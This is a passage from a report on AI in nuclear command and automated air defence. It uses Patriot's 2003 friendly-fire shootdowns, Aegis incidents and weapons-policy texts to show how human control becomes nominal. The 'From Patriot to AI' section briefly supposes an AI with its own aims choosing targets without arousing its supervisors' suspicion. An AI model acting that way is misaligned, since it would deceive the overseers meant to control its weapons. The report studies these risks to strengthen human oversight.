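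The two are compatible if "directly" means at the points where people make decisions. In January 2026, Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at those points, although Strategic Command was exploring how AI could help. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) named one area of progress, the cybersecurity of NC3, and said nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Much less public information is available about Russia and China.

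Most of the uses Hays discusses are proposals or experiments. For *warning*, developers are exploring AI that combines data from several sensors and separates real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight, to avoid false alarms like the one Petrov faced. The US Missile Defense Agency has tried algorithms that pick out missile trajectories from clutter. For *advice*, AI could model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that staff had missed. After an attack, it could estimate which forces had survived and help revise the war plan.

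For *transmission*, AI could notice jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than people can. It might also help authenticate the commands that unlock a weapon. Hays is wary of using AI for authentication because the designers of launch locks built in delay to leave time for human oversight, while developers usually tune AI for speed.

He does not propose using AI to launch nuclear weapons. He puts a strike without human authorisation or veto in the highest of three risk levels, along with automatic retaliation triggered by software that detects deception. The same level includes two uses that leave a person formally in charge: an opaque model whose threat assessments drive a decision to launch on warning, and a recommendation that people treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it. He puts maintenance scheduling, equipment monitoring and training simulators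 in the lowest level.

Hays rates the rerouting of messages as a medium risk. He warns that software could accidentally bypass key decision-makers and cause a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. That rating looks too low. Software that selects which links carry an order also determines who receives it. Even if people still made every decision, a routing mistake could stop a valid launch or cut out the person who would have objected to a bad one.

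Shanahan is more worried about AI outside NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's troop movements, and the summary might end up in a briefing on nuclear options. The president would have no way of knowing that AI had shaped the briefing. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

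In 2025 he thought language models were too brittle and opaque for such work. They have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains because analysts have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists "nuclear-adjacent systems" among the high-risk uses of AI. It recommends stricter approval for riskier systems, independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing, which examines how people behave when they work with a system. Human-factors testing matters most here because it can show in advance whether a tired officer with four minutes to decide ever disagrees with the system. An audit log helps investigators after a mistake, but there may be no investigation after a nuclear launch.

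### Why a leader might automate a threat

The usual argument for automatic launch is defensive. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, so a machine should ensure retaliation. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued for this reason that the United States needs its own dead hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) raises the concern that a government could use the same machine to get its way while attacking someone else.

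One argument for automating nuclear launch starts from a weakness in nuclear threats. If Russia invaded a neighbour and threatened nuclear war against anyone who intervened, NATO might not believe it, because carrying out the threat would invite Russia's own destruction. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows he must swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because the prospect of self-destruction would not stop a computer from launching unless someone programmed it to take that into account.

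Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version they have also confirmed that the system is on.

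The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether Britain should join in crossing it.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and size | September 2023, 800 people | February 2024, about 1,060 people | October 2024, 117 MPs |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
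| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by more than 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

In the first sample, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% of the others. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, so automation was far from a sure deterrent. The first survey also included an explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that statement from the second survey because a real system might allow an override, and the effect on support for crossing the line was then smaller and no longer statistically significant. Each member of the public read one version, but because there were so few MPs, they read both, in random order.

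Automation made the MPs less willing to intervene, but it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought it would be easier to explain backing down to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. In their August article, the two researchers summarise the surveys by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility holds for the public but not for the MPs, who are much closer to the people who would decide.

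A larger problem is that respondents had to accept that the system was on. In a real crisis Putin would have to prove it, which is harder to do with code than with a discarded steering wheel. He would also have good reason to keep a secret override. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty could weaken such threats, but expect even a doubtful claim to raise the perceived risk. They may be right, but these experiments didn't test that.

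They do not recommend automation, and the case against it is strong. Warning systems have raised false alarms. Machine-learning models are opaque, and there is no extensive data on real nuclear wars to train them on. An enemy or a third party might hack the system, either to start a war or to prevent retaliation. An error could also do its damage before anyone understood it. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes before the market recovered.

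An automated threat persuades an opponent only to the extent that nobody can call off the launch, but if nobody can, someone like Petrov could do nothing about a false alarm. Perimeter's trigger was a nuclear explosion, whereas the automated system in the surveys' scenario could launch without one. If its warning system mistook a training flight for a deployment of strike aircraft, it could start a nuclear war over Estonia after NATO had decided to stay out.

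### What governments have promised

No nuclear state has publicly committed to automatic launch, and most have promised some form of human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of these promises, which varies more than the usual summary "a human in the loop" suggests.

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
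| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress, Section 1638 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2025 | China, white paper on arms control | People must "take the ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons under human control |
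| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | United States, report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use |
| 2026 | Russia, report to the same conference (unofficial translation) | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |

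The important difference is between informing a decision and making or executing it. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers both, as does the 2026 American report. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself, so their statement would allow a fully automated warning system. China's white paper is about weapons in general. Shanahan points out that the 2022 promise does not mention AI, and that American diplomats dropped similar language on nuclear weapons from their declaration on responsible military AI before publishing it.

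Russia has promised the least. In its reply to a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia has a point about the missing definitions, but "a decisive role" is no clearer. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

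Section 1638 of the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA* is law, but it is mild, with no ban, penalty or reporting duty. Congress declared it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and listed three ways it might do so: through the functioning of weapons, through the checking of messages from command authorities, and by weakening the principle of positive human action.

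The section opens by welcoming AI as a way to strengthen "the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, presents this as allowing AI in early warning. The text is narrower, since protecting a warning network from hackers is different from interpreting its data, but nothing in the section rules out using AI to interpret the data.

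Congress may go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have forbidden AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft does not. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared separate House and Senate texts.

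### When the warning itself comes from a machine

Section 1638 does not define "positive human action". The phrase plainly rules out a system that launches by itself. It would allow Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, because somebody in the bunker had to act. It would also allow a launch ordered by a president who had six minutes to choose from options that one AI system had ranked, in response to an attack that another had reported, because launch crews would still have to turn their keys.

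The president's action is a real check only if he or an adviser can judge how likely the warning is to be true. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a real attack comes once in a thousand years, and that the warning system always detects it but also raises a serious false alarm every two years. Over a thousand years it produces 500 false alarms and one true one. Someone who knows only that the alarm has sounded should put the chance of a real attack at about 0.2%.

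If a second, independent sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred, five false alarms in a thousand years get past both sensors, along with the real attack. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to one in six, which is a great improvement, but most confirmed alarms are still false. An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, because an attack is more likely then, but people are also readier to believe that one is happening.

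The benefit of a second sensor depends on its independence from the first. Hays notes that the American system requires corroboration from independent sensors and warns that faster, automated assessment could bypass that step. AI that combines data from every sensor into one assessment might be more accurate on average than any sensor alone. But an officer who sees only the result cannot tell whether two instruments agree or whether one model has misread both. He effectively has a single source, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, makes him less likely to look for another. The officers of 1979 and 1980 could check the picture on their displays against the sensor data because the data existed separately.

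The promise to keep people involved in *informing* the decision could close this gap if it meant that someone with enough time and authority to reject the sensor data must examine it before it becomes an assessment. It could also mean that an officer only reads the assessment aloud to the president. The American government has not said publicly which it means. Waiting for bombs to fall before responding protects best against a false alarm, but it means accepting the first blow if the alarm is true.

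A rule about human action also doesn't help when a machine prevents a launch. If AI filtered a real attack out of the warning data, or sent a valid order over a broken communications link, nobody would have launched anything, so the rule would not have been broken. Either error would still violate the "always" requirement, and at least in the case of the lost order, the software would have had direct control of the weapons.

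## Human supervision of automated air defence

Air defence crews have worked with automated weapons for longer than almost anyone else in the armed forces. Their accidents show how a machine can come to control a weapon while a person still sits at the console. This happens when human control is only *nominal*, meaning that a person officially makes the decision but lacks the time, information or skill to decide otherwise. Human control is *effective* when the person making the decision has all three.

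### What people decided in SAGE

The US Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to stop Soviet bombers, and the first sites began operating in 1958. Computers at about two dozen centres combined reports from many radars into tracks, which appeared as moving symbols on a screen. Staff compared the tracks with filed flight plans. If a track matched none of them, the Air Force usually sent a fighter to look. Officers decided whether to treat the aircraft as hostile and which weapon to send against it.

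The computers then did much of the steering. They calculated a course for the fighter and sent it by radio, in some aircraft directly to the autopilot, until the pilot was close enough to attack using his own radar. The pilot could still turn away if he saw that the supposed bomber was an airliner. Bomarc, a missile with a range of several hundred kilometres, joined the network in 1959 and had no pilot to make that last check. Many Bomarcs carried nuclear warheads. SAGE steered them most of the way, and a radar in the nose then guided them to the target.

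Machines therefore handled the "guide" control point and much of "detect", while people identified the target, decided to attack and ordered the launch. Human control was effective largely because Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, which left time to make a telephone call or check again. Ballistic missiles arrived too quickly to allow this.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. In 2003 two people in a van ran each battery's radar and launchers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In *semi-automatic* mode the computer helps identify and rank threats, but nothing fires until an operator authorises it. In *automatic* mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. An operator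 can also abort a missile in flight.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and airliners. Its automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of halting it.

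When the US Army began to field the Patriot air defence system in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was delighted with the results, though it is unclear how good they were. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) contrasts official claims that Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel with a congressional finding of less than 9% overall.

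Over the next decade the Army cut Patriot crews' training and staffed the consoles with less experienced people. It seems to have reasoned that operators needed less skill if the system could fight by itself. Hawley had argued the opposite in a 1992 paper, which circulated inside the Army without effect.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. In the other two, Patriot destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

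In March, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew thought a missile was coming straight for them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

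The British investigators, quoted by Bode and Watts, said the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a full minute would have helped only a crew that doubted the computer and knew how to check it. The investigators also criticised the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles because they covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

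Commanders responded by ordering launchers into standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The order was meant to give commanders a second look at each target.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley is convinced that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the officer either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the supposed target, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18 that happened to be there.

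The commanders' safeguard was control over when launchers were armed. But in automatic mode, arming a launcher while the computer had a target released the weapon, so the safeguard failed as soon as somebody armed a launcher in the ordinary way. By Hawley's account, nobody decided to shoot at anything, which means the machine was in direct control in the strict sense, even though a full chain of command was in place.

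In the Tornado case, by contrast, the Patriot crew did decide to fire. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. That fits the British account of the Tornado. A human in the loop approved the attack, as the rules required, but this did not prevent the mistake.

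### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Even a very accurate system could have produced the 18% error rate. The US Air Force's published tally of the campaign lists about 41,000 coalition sorties in a month. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in the same war, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If the system recognised all nine missiles, it could still have reached that error rate by mistaking a small share of the friendly flights for missiles.

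| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False missiles in the campaign | Share of all "missiles" that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | about 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |

The last row matches what happened. Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000, yet friendly aircraft made up almost a fifth of its targets. At an error rate of one in 1,000, which would look excellent in a test, the label "missile" on an operator's screen would have been wrong more often than right.

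The calculation is rough. Many of the 41,000 flights never came within range of a Patriot radar, while others passed several batteries, each of which could have made an error. In the F/A-18 case, a spurious track triggered the launch, so the error was not a simple misclassification. The table's last row counts only the errors that ended in a shot. A reporter who spent the war with Patriot units described operators who kept seeing false missiles and had to work out which missiles were real, so the software was wrong more often than the losses suggest.

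The same software would have done far better in the war that its automatic mode was designed for. With 500 enemy missiles and 500 friendly flights, an error rate of one in 1,000 gives less than one false missile among 500 real ones, and a crew would be right to trust the screen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found in its review of Patriot's performance that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not mount.

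Anti-radiation missiles are the extreme case. None of the nine successful engagements was against one, and the only target that American Patriots shot down as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado, a misidentified aircraft.

Stricter criteria would have reduced the false alarms, but Bode and Watts explain that software set to match too exact a profile will miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes in at an odd angle. This is the always/never problem again, with conventional weapons. A human supervisor is supposed to reduce this problem by catching the errors that loose criteria let through, but in 2003 the Army had trained its supervisors not to look for them.

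### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how it could have happened. In his email he described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make people vigilant at the right moment. Hawley's team read the inquiry papers, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

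They answered that most people cannot sustain this kind of vigilance. Controlling a system by hand keeps operators aware of what it is doing. Once the computer takes over, they watch a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong, and when something does, they are slow to notice and slower to work out what to do. Their skills also fade from lack of use. Hawley came to think that it is in many respects unreasonable to ask anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

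Training had made this worse. Crews practised fixed drills and passed by completing them correctly, so they had little experience of confusing situations. They learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that information never reached the crews. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

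The result was automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues divide into errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow a machine's wrong instruction. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission. They did what the Army had taught them, so it would be unfair to call them careless.

Hawley places systems like Patriot in the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. Somebody has to be ready to step in because the systems are not reliable enough to run alone, but they work well enough that this person gets little practice and has little reason for suspicion. He writes that such a system is in practice fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained. He adds that officials have been content to say that humans are in control when this means little more than "a warm body" at the console.

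The person nominally in control still took the blame. The board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unjust and based on hindsight.

Hawley specialises in human performance and attributes the failure to it, and he had an interest in showing that his 1992 prediction was right. But the Defense Science Board and the Army's inquiry, which did not share that interest, reached similar conclusions about training and trust. Hawley had also written down most of his explanation 11 years earlier, which is unusual for an explanation of an accident.

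### What the Army got back

The quickest fix was to take the decision to fire away from the Patriot crews. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but they also never fired again, because a ballistic missile usually arrives before a crew can get permission. Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

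The Army then made slower changes, adding more oversight to the steps that lead to a launch and building the 2003 incidents into its training. Instructors began to teach operators how to question a classification and look for evidence against it. Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong to be the simplest and most important change.

It also tried out a larger command post, modelled on the control rooms of Navy cruisers, because it believed two people in a van could no longer do the job. In a 2006 field test of the command post and new software, the trainers completed their scheduled events, but the crews did not reach the expected standard, and mistaken shots at friendly aircraft remained far too frequent. The request to release the software to units nevertheless reported that all was well and barely mentioned the problems with its operators.

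A decade later Hawley still saw such errors in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Courses were not much longer than before, and the Army routinely moved operators to other jobs before they became highly skilled at the console. The Army therefore recovered part of its effective control, mainly by changing who could give permission and what crews believed about the machine, which were relatively easy changes. It did much less to build expertise, which takes years.

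### Iran Air Flight 655

Unlike the Patriot cases, an earlier disaster suggests that crews should sometimes trust their computers more. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's automated air defence system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and told their captain that it was descending towards them.

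The crew of the USS Vincennes had about four minutes between the aircraft's first appearance on radar and the decision to fire, and they were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, whose captain had held his fire, and the Navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot first. The crew took the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostility, although an airliner's pilot might not have been listening on those channels. No senior officer checked the altitude on the display.

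Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian. But the Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts cite, found that the system could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. The investigation is the better authority on what Aegis could do. Both accounts agree about the altitude, however, and a crew that had believed the altitude on the screen would have had good reason to hold fire. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to solve the problem by giving people the last word.

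Aegis did contribute to the confusion, though. It had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number went to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. The Navy later spent seven years studying how people work under such stress and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays.

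Another American ship nearby, the USS Sides, received the same radar data through a data link but had no Aegis system of its own. Its captain did not fire, because he thought the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. He and his crew were under less pressure, which may explain the difference, but his decision shows that a person could reach the right answer from the available information.

### How the Army and the Navy use similar machines

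Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation's habits shape automation bias as much as its technology does. The two systems have nearly the same functions. Both can identify tracks by themselves, propose targets for a person to approve, and run in a mode in which they fire unless somebody intervenes.

In its 2002 guidance, the Army told Patriot crews to treat that last mode as the default. The Navy gave more of the work to people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe could well be faulty.

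The comparison is helpful because the technology is roughly constant, but it cannot show which approach is safer. The services faced different threats in different places, and two or three accidents are far too few to estimate a rate. The Navy's preference for human judgement also does not imply restraint. Under the same manual, if time was short and a contact did not answer correctly, sailors were to follow the rule that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The crew that shot down the Tornado followed much the same rule. A sailor identifying a track by hand will make the same mistake as a computer if both treat silence as proof of hostility.

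### Twenty-eight systems

To look for the same pattern more widely, Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. It contains 11 short-range systems that protect ships or bases at the last moment, 11 that cover a larger area, and six built to stop ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded what it can do automatically and how upgrades have changed it. Where they could find the figures, they also recorded how fast it reacts and how many targets it can follow.

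In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. The study questions how much a supervisor can consider in that time, and concludes that decades of upgrades have left people with jobs that are "minimal but impossibly complex". It argues that a person needs more than a stop button to have meaningful control over a particular attack. He or she must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its choice.

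The catalogue draws on manufacturers' brochures, government fact sheets and press reports, and includes a warning that its entries are indicative. A greater limitation is that it lists only what systems can do. Armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret, so outsiders do not know how often they use the automatic modes.

The accidents that Bode and Watts examine alongside the catalogue also vary in how much they involved automation. An Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. The crew had warnings of incoming cruise missiles, about ten seconds to interpret their radar, and no working link to their superiors. Bode and Watts think the launcher was probably in manual mode, because an airliner would not have matched its automatic criteria for a cruise missile. The crew lacked information more than authority over the machine. The same seems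 true of whoever shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, apparently from a launcher working without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it.

The paper argues that using air defence systems has quietly led governments to regard a few seconds of supervision as acceptable, while diplomats at the United Nations debate "meaningful human control" as if it were a question about future weapons. As evidence, it cites the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons but has said that two widely used air defence systems, Phalanx and Iron Dome, seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful control.

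The campaign may be right about those two. They shoot at shells, rockets and missiles within narrow limits, and a captain who switches on a last-ditch gun in an empty sea has already made most of the decision to fire. Having only six seconds to veto a shot matters little if nothing else is likely to fly into range. A Patriot commander beneath a busy air corridor can't make that decision in advance, because he doesn't know what will appear. Choosing when to switch a weapon on therefore gives a person more control when its surroundings are more predictable.

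### Errors in recent wars

American forces have lost several aircraft to their own or allied fire since late 2024. These losses are weaker evidence about automation than they first appear.

The closest parallel to Patriot is the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship. In December 2024 it shot down an F/A-18 that was returning from a raid on the Houthis in Yemen and had been mistaken for an incoming missile, The Washington Times (2025) reported. It narrowly missed a second jet, and nobody died. The Houthis had responded to the raid with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on board, meaning that people did not challenge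 a mistake firmly enough. The Navy's summary does not mention automation, but the failure looks very much like Patriot's, and it happened in the service that had organised itself around human judgement.

On 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays reports from officials that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired all three missiles. If so, a pilot made the mistake, and the case has little to do with supervising an automated missile battery.

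An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after another American aircraft fired on it, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The investigation is still open. The Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". *Iran war* (Abraham), a survey of such incidents, also mentions two American helicopters that American fighters shot down over Iraq in 1994. People misidentify aircraft even when no computer is involved, so a fair judgement of automated air defence would have to compare its errors with theirs. Nobody has published the figures needed for that comparison.

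### From Patriot to AI

The Army lost effective control of Patriot through ordinary decisions about training, postings and default settings, and did not notice until the system had shot down friendly aircraft. An armed force could lose control of an AI system in the same way, whether the AI directs a launcher or only draws up a list of targets. Patriot had no aims of its own, but if an AI system did, its supervisors might already be in the habit of accepting its output.

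That is still far from an AI using the weapons for its own purposes. Patriot's errors affected whichever aircraft happened to match its criteria or be in the wrong place. An AI pursuing its own ends would have to choose the targets without arousing suspicion. The Air Force withdrew permission to fire after two wrong shots in 2003. An AI that depended on its supervisors' trust would probably lose it about as quickly, unless its first use of the weapon was decisive or nobody could tell that the target was wrong.

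Better software may weaken human supervision further. AI would probably mistake fewer aircraft for missiles than Patriot did, which would save lives. But operators who see only one such error in a career probably won't learn to check for them, as they would if they saw one every week. Hawley's remedy is to train operators on hard cases that include deliberate surprises. As real errors grow rarer, this training becomes more necessary but also harder to justify to whoever pays for it.

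General-purpose AI models can answer an operator's questions in plain language, which none of the systems in these accidents could do. Their answers might help a crew catch a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing, and there are no past cases in air defence to judge from.

How much control people can take back also depends on how heavily the enemy is attacking. The Air Force could keep Patriot from firing in April 2003 with little risk because Iraq had almost stopped launching missiles. Despite his warnings, Hawley accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles requires a high degree of automation, because people could not keep up if they had to approve every shot. If a commander switched off automatic fire during such an attack, some of the missiles would get through.

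## Autonomous weapons and what people still do by hand

Patriot and Aegis engage targets that come to them. Many newer weapons search for their targets, and the person who launches one often can't know exactly what it will meet. Such a weapon has to find a target, select it and hit it. Software took over guiding homing torpedoes and missiles to their targets decades ago. Most arguments about autonomous weapons are about who or what selects the target.

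### What makes a weapon autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines the American categories described earlier. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Software on a semi-autonomous weapon may search for targets, identify them, point them out, choose when to fire and steer to impact, as long as an operator decides which target to attack.

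The two definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets alone, but semi-autonomous if its makers and users *intend* it to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that could choose its own targets, but whose users never intend it to, might meet both definitions. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review of weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It also forbids commanders to modify a weapon, or use it in a new way, so that it escapes that review. But an autonomous function could still go unreviewed if nobody admits intending to use it.

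Sea mines have always selected and attacked ships without an operator, but the directive excludes them, along with cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which it distinguishes from the lowest possible risk because a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. The "never" half of the requirement for nuclear weapons is much stricter.

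On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and required a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to American policy. It is harder to tell how the Pentagon applies that text. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department discloses little about which weapons it reviews under the directive.

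The mistaken belief that the directive requires a human in the loop persists even inside the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop". Officers who believe the rule is stricter than it is may do no harm, but a successor who read the directive more carefully would not be bound by their belief.

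China has proposed a much narrower definition. In a 2018 position paper for talks at the United Nations, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch can therefore be autonomous under the American definition but not under the Chinese one. Hardly any existing weapon has all five features, so a government could accept a ban on those terms and give up almost nothing. The UN's leadership wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security attributes the failure to agree on one largely to disputes over what it would cover.

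### From homing missiles to drones that hunt

*Homing munitions*, such as the fire-and-forget missile discussed earlier, are the least autonomous weapons in this section. Those that start searching for a target only after launch attack whatever their sensor finds, so a crew that fires one carelessly lets it select the target.

*Loitering munitions* can wait over an area before they attack, and they differ widely in how much they do without a person. Operators flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 by hand and gave up control only for the final dive, when the software could keep following the chosen target if the radio link failed. The Israeli Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, detects and destroys radars. Its crew choose where and when to send it, but the weapon selects which radar to attack. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition.

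Harpy could do this without modern AI because a radar reveals its position when it transmits. It is much harder to recognise a lorry from the air and tell whether it is military or civilian. AI has made it possible to build weapons that search for such targets, but these weapons can go wrong in more ways than Harpy could.

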